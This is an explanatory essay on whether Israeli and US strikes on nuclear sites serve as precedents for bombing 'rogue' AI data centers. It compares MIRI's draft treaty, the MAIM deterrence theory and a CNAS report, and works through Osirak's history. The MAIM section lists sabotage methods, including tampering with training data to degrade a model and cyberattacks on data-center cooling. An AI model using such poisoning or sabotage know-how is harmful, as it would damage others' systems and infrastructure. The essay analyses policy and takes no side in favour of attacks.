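# Military Strikes on Weapons Facilities as a Precedent for Destroying Rogue Data Centers

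## The comparison between weapons facilities and data centers

In a TIME article published on March 29, 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He was proposing a worldwide ban on training large AI systems. He argued that if intelligence agencies learned that a country outside the ban was building a large cluster of AI processors, the states that had agreed to the ban should be ready to bomb the site, and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban. A rogue data center, in this sense, is an AI development facility that an international agreement forbids, whether or not the host country has joined the agreement.

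Governments have bombed nuclear facilities several times to keep another state from getting nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in 1981 and a reactor at Al Kibar in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States have attacked Iran's nuclear sites since June 2025. Yudkowsky named Osirak as a precedent in a note he added two days after the article appeared. The relevance of these cases to data centers depends partly on how similar the two kinds of facility are.

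### What happens in an AI data center

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest sites, defines an AI data center as one or more buildings, usually within 10 kilometers of each other, that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. The largest it knows of is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, whose computers draw 1,246 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, and a site in Wisconsin should pass 2,200 megawatts in 2028. Epoch bases its data center estimates on outside evidence, such as building permits and satellite images, and believes about four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

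These buildings are full of AI chips, which are processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, explains in its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) that a GPU can perform many calculations at the same time, which an ordinary processor cannot. A GPU needs a server with memory, storage and an ordinary processor, so vendors often sell GPUs already mounted in racks. Epoch puts the computing power of Colossus 2 at the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100s, a widely used GPU from the American company Nvidia. Few firms can make such chips. Nvidia designs its own but relies on other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. A single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

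A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes the process. The model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the model makes mistakes. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A further stage refines the model for particular uses, with less computing and more human labor. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

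The purpose of the training run is to produce the model weights, which are the strengths of all those connections stored as numbers. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file and run the model on chips elsewhere. Some developers publish their weights for download, while others keep them private and let customers use the model over the internet. Nobody can recall published weights once other people have downloaded them.

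Epoch AI points out that data center operators can run many jobs in parallel and divide a site among users. A building used to train a forbidden model may therefore also be used to answer ordinary customers' questions.

### Two routes to a nuclear weapon

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is a shortage of fissile material, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). The atoms in this material split when slow neutrons strike them, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can sustain the reaction under the right conditions. The two most important fissile materials for weapons are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which states produce in quite different buildings.

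Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier, has very similar properties and is unsuitable for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* describes the method Iran has used, in which operators turn the uranium into a gas and spin it at high speed in centrifuges. Each pass removes a little more of the uranium-238. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons contain about 90 percent. Much of the time and effort goes into the first few percent, so reactor fuel is closer to weapons material than those figures suggest. For this reason, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* estimates that a country with a working enrichment plant is often only months from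 having enough material for a weapon, an interval analysts call the breakout time.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so states make it in nuclear reactors, where neutrons turn part of the uranium fuel into plutonium. They then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant. This is easier than enrichment because it separates different elements rather than two forms of uranium, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the plant needs heavy shielding and remote-controlled equipment. Some reactor designs suit plutonium production much better than others, and the Council on Foreign Relations treats a reactor with one of the better-suited designs as a sign that a country could be building weapons.

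Israel's strikes on the Osirak and Al Kibar reactors targeted the plutonium route to a bomb. The strikes on Iran mainly targeted enrichment plants, which are part of the uranium route. On either route, a state that has the material must still cast and machine it into parts and build a device to set it off.

A data center is comparable to a reactor or a centrifuge hall because each is a large, expensive plant that a project needs for weeks or months to make something small. The chips correspond to the centrifuges, and the model's weights to the fissile material. Outsiders also have trouble telling what either kind of plant is for. The Union of Concerned Scientists warns that operators can reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to make weapons material. Similarly, the same chips can train a permitted model or a banned one. The comparison fails for the finished product, because weights, unlike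 enriched uranium, can be copied and kept in many places at once.

### Preventive strikes and other attacks

A preventive strike is meant to stop a danger that may arise later, when no enemy attack is imminent. Israel's raid on Osirak is the standard example. A preemptive strike is meant to forestall an enemy attack that the striking state believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's bombing of Egypt's airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, although historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack. The Royal Australian Air Force distinguishes the two in nearly the same way, with prevention keeping an adversary from acquiring the means to attack and preemption responding to an obvious threat of attack.

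Wartime bombing differs from a peacetime raid. In 1991 an American-led coalition bombed Tuwaitha, the complex where Osirak had stood, during the Gulf War. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, who describe their research at Good Authority, put such attacks in the same dataset as "bolt from the blue" raids like the one in 1981. Wartime cases are useful evidence of what bombs do to a nuclear program, but much weaker evidence of a strike's political consequences, because the two sides were already fighting.

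Covert sabotage has the same aim as an open attack, but the state responsible can deny it. The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. At least four countries have also captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists, across nine national nuclear programs, according to a dataset compiled by Georgia Tech researchers.

The distinction between prevention and preemption matters the most politically. Patrick Sullivan, an army colonel who directs the Modern War Institute at West Point, explains why in *Operation Opera Redux*, an essay he wrote before the June 2025 strikes on Iran. Other governments accept a preemptive strike as self-defense because no state has to wait for an imminent attack. They object to a preventive strike, made years ahead, because the attacker still had other ways of dealing with the threat. Sullivan also uses the political scientist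 Scott Silverstone's idea of a "preventive war paradox", in which a military action succeeds as an operation but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

The moment when prevention becomes preemption is hard to identify for a nuclear program. Sullivan argues that waiting until the other state has tested a bomb is too late, because a failed attack could then bring nuclear retaliation. Striking just before breakout requires intelligence that leaves no doubt, which governments rarely have, so they will tend to strike earlier, perhaps early enough to bomb a peaceful program. He concludes that there is probably no natural tipping point and that governments have to choose one.

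The choice would probably be harder with AI. Physicists know roughly how much enriched uranium a weapon requires, and inspectors can measure how much a state has if it admits them. Nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in his article. He later wrote of destroying a data center "preemptively", but the strike he had in mind is preventive in the ordinary sense of the word, because there would be no enemy attack to forestall. Even a government that thought catastrophe was weeks away would be trying to stop something closer to an accident.

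### What a precedent can show

People who call Osirak a precedent may mean that the method works. The raid succeeded in the narrow sense that the aircraft reached the reactor and destroyed it, as Sullivan grants. But whether this left Iraq further from a bomb is disputed.

They may instead mean that other states will tolerate such an attack. The same raid seems to be evidence against this, since much of the world, including the United States, condemned it. But a government that condemns an attack and then does nothing has tolerated it in practice.

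Calling the strikes a precedent may also mean that a threat to strike again is believable. A government deciding whether to build a facility has to judge whether it will be attacked, and the wisdom or legality of earlier strikes matters to that government only if it affects the chance of another. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which attackers targeted nuclear facilities or materials, all in countries without nuclear weapons, though he calls such attacks relatively rare. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, examined the strikes up to 2000 together with cases in which a state seriously considered one. Their results go against the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation keeps states from attacking. States were more likely to attack when they believed the other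 country might use nuclear weapons or otherwise turn aggressive, and governments that saw a serious threat accepted substantial harm to their own interests to remove it.

If that pattern carries over, a threat to bomb a data center would be about as believable as the threatening government's fear of AI. A state racing to build the same systems would have trouble convincing anyone. This sense of precedent also depends least on the others, because a raid that achieves little and is condemned on all sides can still persuade the next target government that it will be bombed too.

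### The argument in five premises

Someone who argues from the nuclear cases to a policy of striking rogue data centers has to hold roughly the following.

1. *Past strikes set weapons programs back by more than they spurred them on.* What a strike buys is delay, the time between when a program would have reached its goal without the strike and when it could reach it afterwards. If bombing makes a government try harder, the attacker may shorten the very wait it meant to lengthen.

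2. *Destroying a data center removes something an AI project cannot soon replace.* Such a thing is a bottleneck. A developer who can carry on elsewhere with other chips and a copy of the weights has lost a great deal of money and perhaps very little time.

3. *AI facilities will stay within reach, neither buried too deep nor spread too widely.* Burying, reinforcing or defending a site is hardening, and dividing a program among many sites so that no single strike can end it is dispersal. A state that takes the threat seriously has a reason to begin on both before any aircraft leaves the ground.

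4. *The strike will not grow into a war worse than the danger it averts.* Such growth, in the intensity of a conflict, in its range of targets or in the number of states fighting, is escalation. This premise decides whether a strike that works is worth making, and the answer turns as much on how great the danger from AI is as on what the other side does next.

5. *Some rule or authority makes the strike enforcement and not aggression.* Without one, any state could bomb a rival's data center and call it safety.

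Only the premise about past strikes is purely historical. If it is false, the nuclear cases no longer support attacking data centers, though such an attack might still succeed for other reasons. Whether lessons about reactors and centrifuges apply to chips at all depends on the premises about bottlenecks and reach. One of these can be false while the other is true, since a data center may be easy to hit but hardly worth hitting. The five premises together are much less certain than any one alone. If each has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

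The threat of a strike could deter a government from building an expensive facility that it expects to lose, even if the loss would set the project back by only a few months. An advocate who relies on deterrence can therefore use weaker premises about delay and bottlenecks. The premise about escalation then matters more, because the threat must be credible to a state that may doubt whether anyone would risk a war to carry it out.

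## Who has proposed striking data centers, and for what purpose

People who discuss bombing data centers have at least three aims. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to enforce a ban on dangerous AI development in every country, including those carrying out the strikes. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival powers to deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening each other's most ambitious AI projects. Jacob Stokes, an analyst at a Washington think tank, has asked the US government to study how it could stop China from reaching human-level AI first. The attacker, target and timing would differ for each aim, so a nuclear precedent may fit one of them and not the others.

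In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain for a more familiar reason, its war with the United States.

### Enforcing a worldwide ban

Yudkowsky wrote *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* in 2023 in answer to an open letter that asked AI labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He called on governments to close every large GPU cluster, stop every large training run and cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, lowering the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. He allowed no exception for governments or armed forces. He also wanted states to track every GPU sold and to make immediate agreements to keep the work from moving abroad. The airstrike he proposed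 was a last resort for enforcing these controls.

He also told governments not to frame anything as a conflict between national interests. Such a strike would target whoever breaks the limit, whether friend or rival.

Much of the reaction concerned nuclear war. Yudkowsky wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that would make large training runs less likely, and Vice reported this under the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. The headline had some basis, because in the same passage he ranked preventing human extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. But he proposed only accepting a risk of nuclear war, and the attack he described was an airstrike on a data center.

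Other critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He replied that politics rests on force and that a writer should admit it, in a statement a forum user reposted as *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*. He cited George Orwell, who thought totalitarians hid the harm done by brutal policies behind vague words, and Robert Heinlein, who thought unarmed citizens were not morally better than the police and soldiers defending them. Yudkowsky meant force used by states. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argued that a well-run state makes its violence predictable so that people can avoid it. An airstrike on an illegal data center could meet that standard if governments announced the limits beforehand, but the standard rules out a private attack on an AI company, because the victims would have broken no law and had no warning.

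The comparison with law is weaker for countries that never accepted the ban. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article defended the proposal as an enforceable international treaty. Another replied that it went considerably further, because Yudkowsky would attack any country that built large enough systems, even one that had signed no treaty.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would ban anyone from holding more than eight of the best GPUs without oversight, according to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review. Under their proposal, an international coalition would destroy rogue data centers by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes." Another hostile review, The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, mocks the idea that the great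 powers would trust one another to do this, and that China would accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research. How the powers would come to trust one another is a fair question, and MIRI's draft treaties are partly meant to answer it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the fuller of these proposals. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also ban keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025,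 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a company that repeated that work would violate the agreement.

The limit on chips matters more to an attacker than the 10²⁴ FLOP limit on training. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen running at half that speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while Colossus 2, with the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million, would need less than half an hour. A run large enough to be dangerous might last weeks, but a run to 10²⁴ FLOP at such a site would be over before any government could detect the breach, consult its allies and launch aircraft. The government would have to act against the unmonitored chips regardless of what they were computing.

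Article XII of the draft, on the use of force, allows a member to take what Scher and colleagues call a Protective Action when there is credible evidence that someone is breaking the agreement's rules, or is about to, in order to develop or deploy superintelligence. The offender can be a private group or a state, whether or not that state is part of the agreement. The action can be a cyber operation, a seizure of chips, or a military attack on AI hardware and the facilities that directly support it, but it must be necessary and proportionate.

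*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book, does not require members to prove what a data center is for. If a developer exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorization, members assume that it is trying to build superintelligence. This makes a violation much easier to establish, but it also means that members treat a careless company like a reckless one.

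Scher and colleagues make force a last resort because it does harm and may start a wider conflict. Members should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may skip these steps in an emergency or when time is short. This exception is large, because a government frightened enough to consider bombing a data center will probably think that time is short.

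A state that attacks must publish its purpose, the activities and assets it is targeting, and the conditions on which it will stop. It may not use the attack to gain territory or overthrow a government. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, or once the owner has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips. The other members promise not to retaliate.

The agreement's Executive Council reviews the attack only after it has happened. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose extra monitoring on the attacker, require it to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against it. The council would begin with only two members, the United States and China. They are the states best able to carry out such a strike, so each would in effect be judging the other. The treaty that accompanies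 the book has a council of 15, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and settles most questions by majority vote. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can respond and adapt more easily.

Scher and colleagues also set short deadlines for disputes. A government accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council calls for an inspection, the government must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope that members will wait for a ruling if it comes this quickly, but they concede that no agreement can restrain a state that thinks its security requires it to act.

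A state that leaves the agreement can also be attacked if it tries to build superintelligence. To leave, it must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. North Korea is a warning about withdrawal, since it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, sanctions did not make it give up its weapons program.

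Arms control agreements usually leave threats of this kind unstated, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could too. They state the threat because the agreement depends on deterrence, which works better when everyone knows the consequences, and because a written rule can include safeguards against abuse. They are particularly concerned about governments that think superintelligence would be a benefit, since fear of the technology will not restrain them and something else must deter them. Their precedents include Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998. Desert Fox is the closest match to Article XII, because Iraq was already subject to inspections and had obstructed them.

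Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a government would race to superintelligence only if it expected a decisive military advantage, and that such a government should also expect its rivals to fight before they let it win. Fear of that conflict may be enough to hold an agreement together without a clause about airstrikes. The disagreement with MIRI is smaller than it looks, since the fear is reasonable only if somebody might really attack. But Katzke and Futerman's reasoning applies best to governments that already see AI as a military prize. Without an explicit warning like the one in Article XII, a government that regards its data centers as an ordinary industry might not realize that anyone would go to war over them.

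### Deterrence between rivals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence that does not rely on a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that rivals have reason to sabotage a state's superintelligence project, because a state that alone controlled a superintelligence could threaten the survival of the others, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. If every government expects sabotage, none has much to gain from an all-out attempt to build one. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post presenting the paper, lists methods ranging from covert operations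 that degrade training runs to physical damage to AI infrastructure.

The full paper arranges these methods in order of severity. Intelligence agencies first spy on a rival to learn what it is building. They may then recruit insiders or use hackers to spoil the work quietly, for example by tampering with the training data so that the finished model performs badly. If this fails, they can launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant, which the victim will certainly notice. Kinetic strikes, meaning bombs or missiles, come next. The conflict could then widen to include threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that kinetic strikes will probably be unnecessary.

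MAIM also has a much narrower target than a ban. A rival has no reason to attack a data center that only runs chatbots for paying customers, however large. Its target would be a project that could give one state a lasting monopoly of power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind the leading American ones, so for now the project most exposed to sabotage is probably American and the most likely saboteur is China. Americans who support MAIM as a way to deter China would also have to accept that risk.

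*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the reasoning behind MAIM step by step. That reasoning starts from the forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and will therefore attack the rival's data centers or the energy supplies that AI training requires. The forecast could fail because a government might not believe that superintelligence is coming, or might believe it and still not dare to attack.

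Critics have objected that AI progress is too hard to observe for this kind of deterrence to work. Early-warning systems can detect a missile launch, but a better training algorithm doesn't change how a data center looks from outside. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely partly on spies, since AI companies have been poor at protecting their secrets. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, possibly conducted partly by AI, to confirm that a rival's data center only served customers.

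The argument from espionage is plausible for now. Wildeford judges in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. But a government that can steal the leader's weights has less need to bomb the leader's data center, because it can keep up by copying. And if the companies improve their security, as the US government would like, China will know less about American projects and may become more nervous. Inspections would help, but a state that agreed to them would already be close to accepting a treaty.

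Another objection is that nobody knows where the red line is. During the Cold War each side knew that a nuclear attack would bring a nuclear reply, but AI systems improve by degrees, and no single model marks the start of a bid for dominance. The best candidate for a line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation speeds up the next. That line is clear enough in principle, but in practice AI has been taking over the work gradually. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large companies already credited it with a substantial share of their code. A government watching that share rise would have to choose when to act, the same difficulty Sullivan found with nuclear programs approaching breakout.

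Deterrence can work even if the threat is somewhat vague, because a company that does not know exactly what would provoke an attack may stay well away from anything that could. The greater danger is that one side unknowingly crosses a line, and the government that made the threat must then either launch an attack its rival did not expect or admit that the threat was empty.

A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat to strike data centers is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit the other hard enough without using nuclear weapons. If so, MAIM would depend mainly on covert sabotage, and Stuxnet would be a closer precedent for it than Osirak.

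### Stopping a rival from getting there first

Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the Indo-Pacific program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS on August 27, 2026, he examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. He defines AGI as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. He assumes for the sake of analysis that it is imminent or already exists, and does not predict when or whether it will arrive.

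The executive summary ends with nine recommendations for American policymakers, none of which is to carry out a bombing. The relevant one is to hold a scenario exercise testing "when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI." Others are to open diplomatic channels with China about AI, find better ways to track progress toward AGI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

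Stokes does discuss military strikes in the body of the report. In one of his scenarios, the United States is the "laggard state," behind China. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes writes that such a state could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes also notes that conventional weapons can destroy data centers. The options he wants the government to study include bombing the sites that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before China has finished building it. But in a passage quoted in the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he calls this the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war.

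At an online event in early September 2026, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this task to that of an earlier generation of officials, who learned how nuclear weapons worked and based policy on the science.

Some coverage misreported the exercise as a recommendation to attack. The German headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) describes it as a crazy proposal that the United States "should" bomb China's AGI data centers. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI incident database entry with a machine-written summary, has the same mistake in its title. Wilkins's headline is more accurate, since Stokes does want the government to consider strikes.

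Officials who chose the sites, the weapons and the standard of evidence, even as an exercise, would have done much of the planning for an attack. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking Chinese data centers because of how China might use them in the future would be the height of recklessness.

Stokes's own analysis gives reasons for caution. He thinks AGI is less central to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley, and may never become central in China. He argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate the world, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. He also warns that AGI may arrive without a distinct moment that outsiders could observe. A strike to keep China from reaching AGI first makes sense only if officials can tell that China is about to reach it, and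 if being first is worth a war.

Of the three purposes, this one is the most like the raid on Osirak. Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, already had nuclear weapons in 1981 when it acted to keep Iraq from getting them. The strikes on Iran are a more mixed case. Iran is a member of the treaty and had promised not to build a bomb, but both states that attacked it have nuclear weapons. Neither case closely resembles MIRI's proposal, in which the attacker also gives up the technology it is bombing. This difference makes the nuclear raids weaker precedents for enforcing a ban, but it also suggests that other countries might accept a ban more easily than they accepted the raids, since it would bind powerful states too.

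### The same data center under each purpose

Suppose a company in western China opens a data center with the equivalent of a million H100s and refuses to admit foreign inspectors. The company is training a model for coding and customer service, which it expects to match the best American models of the previous year.

If MIRI's agreement were in force, the company would be in breach as soon as it networked the chips without monitoring, even though the model is unremarkable. Any member could eventually attack the site, although sanctions should come first, and the company could prevent an attack by giving up the chips. The hardest part would be political, because China would hold one of the two seats on the council.

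Under MAIM, the United States would leave the building alone, because a model that is a year behind doesn't threaten anyone's survival. American intelligence agencies would keep watching the site, and their assessment would change if the company let AI systems use it to do AI research on their own. Even then, hackers would probably try to sabotage the work before anyone considered bombing the site.

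A government that wanted only to stay ahead of China would also leave the site alone for now. It would watch for signs that the company was about to reach AGI before any American firm. If it saw them, good safety practices would not protect the site, because the government would object to who owned the AGI.

If the same building were in Texas, the ban would still apply, and the US government would have to close the site or risk an attack by China. Under MAIM, the building could become a target for Chinese sabotage if its owner used it to try for a decisive lead. Officials who want to beat China would help the company get power to the site sooner.

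The purposes also require delays of different lengths. Scher and colleagues want to hold back superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which could take decades, so a raid that set the Chinese company back eight months would achieve little by itself. A government that expected its own companies to reach AGI within six months might consider the same raid a complete success. For MAIM, an eight-month delay would be enough if the attacker could strike again when it ended.

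## How much time a strike buys: Osirak in 1981 and Al Kibar in 2007

The delay from a strike is the difference between when a country would have finished a nuclear weapon without the strike and when it finishes one after it. Neither Iraq nor Syria ever built a weapon, so any claim about how much time Israel gained by bombing Osirak and Al Kibar compares two estimated dates. People who disagree about the raids mostly disagree about what would have happened without them.

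### How a successful strike can shorten the wait

The damage from a strike is a poor guide to the delay. For example, a government that needs another 4,000 worker-years to finish a bomb and employs 400 people on it would finish in ten years. If a strike destroys equipment and materials that took 1,600 worker-years to produce, 5,600 worker-years remain, and the same staff would need 14 years, a delay of four years. But if the attack frightens the government into raising the staff to 1,200, the work would take only about four years and eight months, and the government would finish the bomb about five years and four months sooner than it would have without the strike.

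In general, let W be the work remaining before the strike, L the work the strike adds, r the amount the original staff does in a year, and m the factor by which the government multiplies its effort afterwards. Then

delay = (W + L) / (m × r) − W / r

and the delay is negative whenever m is greater than 1 + L/W. In the example that threshold is 1.4, so a 40 percent increase in effort cancels the strike. L covers more than rebuilding. If the attack forces the state to adopt a harder method, the additional work counts too.

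In real programs, tripling the staff seldom triples the speed of work, particularly when experienced people are scarce. Some governments would have expanded their programs anyway, in which case the strike explains only part of the increase. A government with no serious plan to build a bomb has no completion date to delay, so an attack that provokes it into starting can only bring a bomb nearer.

### The reactor France sold to Iraq

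Iraq began negotiating with France for a large reactor around the end of 1974. It wanted a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. According to the political scientist Dan Reiter in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, France agreed in 1975 to supply a 70-megawatt Osiris-model research reactor instead, with a small companion reactor. The fuel sat in a pool of ordinary water. The French called the plant Osirak, and the Iraqis called it Tammuz.

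Israel had reason to suspect the purchase. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called it the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon, whatever its declared purpose. Israeli diplomats spent years trying to stop the project, and in April 1979 Israeli agents bombed a plant in La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, damaging the reactor cores before France could ship them.

On Sunday, June 7, 1981, eight F-16s and six F-15s took off from Etzion air base to bomb Osirak. Israeli planners chose a Sunday because they expected the French technicians to be at home, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak*. Each F-16 carried two unguided 2,000-pound bombs, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005), a study by an American fighter pilot who interviewed senior Israeli policymakers, puts the time over the target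 at less than 90 seconds. The bombs destroyed the large reactor, which had not yet started operating, and the hall below it, where Iraq might also have exposed uranium to neutrons. One French technician died, and every Israeli pilot returned. The UN Security Council condemned the attack in Resolution 487. Iraq, which was already fighting Iran, did not retaliate.

Whether Israel destroyed a bomb factory depends partly on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Iraqi engineers would have had to put extra uranium in or around the core, and a reactor cooled by ordinary water has few spare neutrons to turn that uranium into plutonium. Reiter collects estimates of the reactor's potential output that differ by a factor of eight. The table adds how long the reactor would have taken to make 5 kilograms under each estimate. Reiter gives that amount for the most compact type of bomb, which Iraq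 may not have known how to build.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2 years 6 months |
| France | 4 kg | 1 year 3 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

Two other estimates fall well outside this range. The Congressional Research Service estimated in 1981 that producing enough material for one warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years. Jeremy Tamsett, who wrote what Reiter considers the best defense of the raid, assumed an output of 25 kilograms a year.

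None of these figures account for outside monitoring of the reactor. French technicians worked there continuously and filed daily reports. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks civilian nuclear programs, were to visit every two to four weeks. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods, weighing up to 20 kilograms each, in and out of the pool some 1,200 times. It would also have used up the French-supplied fuel faster than research did. Reiter concludes that France would probably have noticed and cut Iraq off.

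Some contemporaries trusted the inspections less. Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors out for several months in 1980, after Iranian aircraft bombed the site, saying the building was unsafe. It could also have blinded surveillance cameras by ordering a wartime blackout, as it did in January 1981. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on during the 1980 episode and that the IAEA afterwards accounted for all the fuel. That is a fair answer for a reactor that had not started up, but it is less reassuring for a case where a government has a running reactor and has decided to stop cooperating.

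The fuel was a more direct danger. In 1980 France delivered about 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent, which is suitable for a weapon. French engineers had by then developed a substitute called Caramel, which was enriched to about 7 percent and useless as the core of a bomb. After the raid, France announced that it would supply only Caramel to any rebuilt reactor. The raid left the 12 kilograms untouched, and they stayed in Iraq under IAEA supervision.

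### What Iraq did after the raid

Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, had been in prison since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. In September 1981, three months after the raid, Saddam brought him back to the nuclear program, which Jafar later ran. Reiter, drawing on the memoirs of Jafar and other Iraqi scientists, reports that Saddam told Jafar Iraq would need a deterrent against Israel and would build it in secret. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraqi scientists worked at sites the inspectors did not know about.

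*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources for its history of the program and finds that the raid had mixed effects. The raid triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed. It also left Iraq without a reactor to learn from, which forced the program to turn to uranium enrichment, a harder and slower route. Despite what Braut-Hegghammer calls gross inefficiencies, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. In the formula, the raid increased both L and m.

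She interviewed several of the scientists, and iranians.global quotes her calling Iraq's pursuit of a weapon before the raid "both directionless and disorganized." Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, explains that Iraq wanted experience from Osirak and did not intend to make its bomb material there. Its scientists would need that experience if Iraq later obtained a reactor that was better at making plutonium and free of inspectors.

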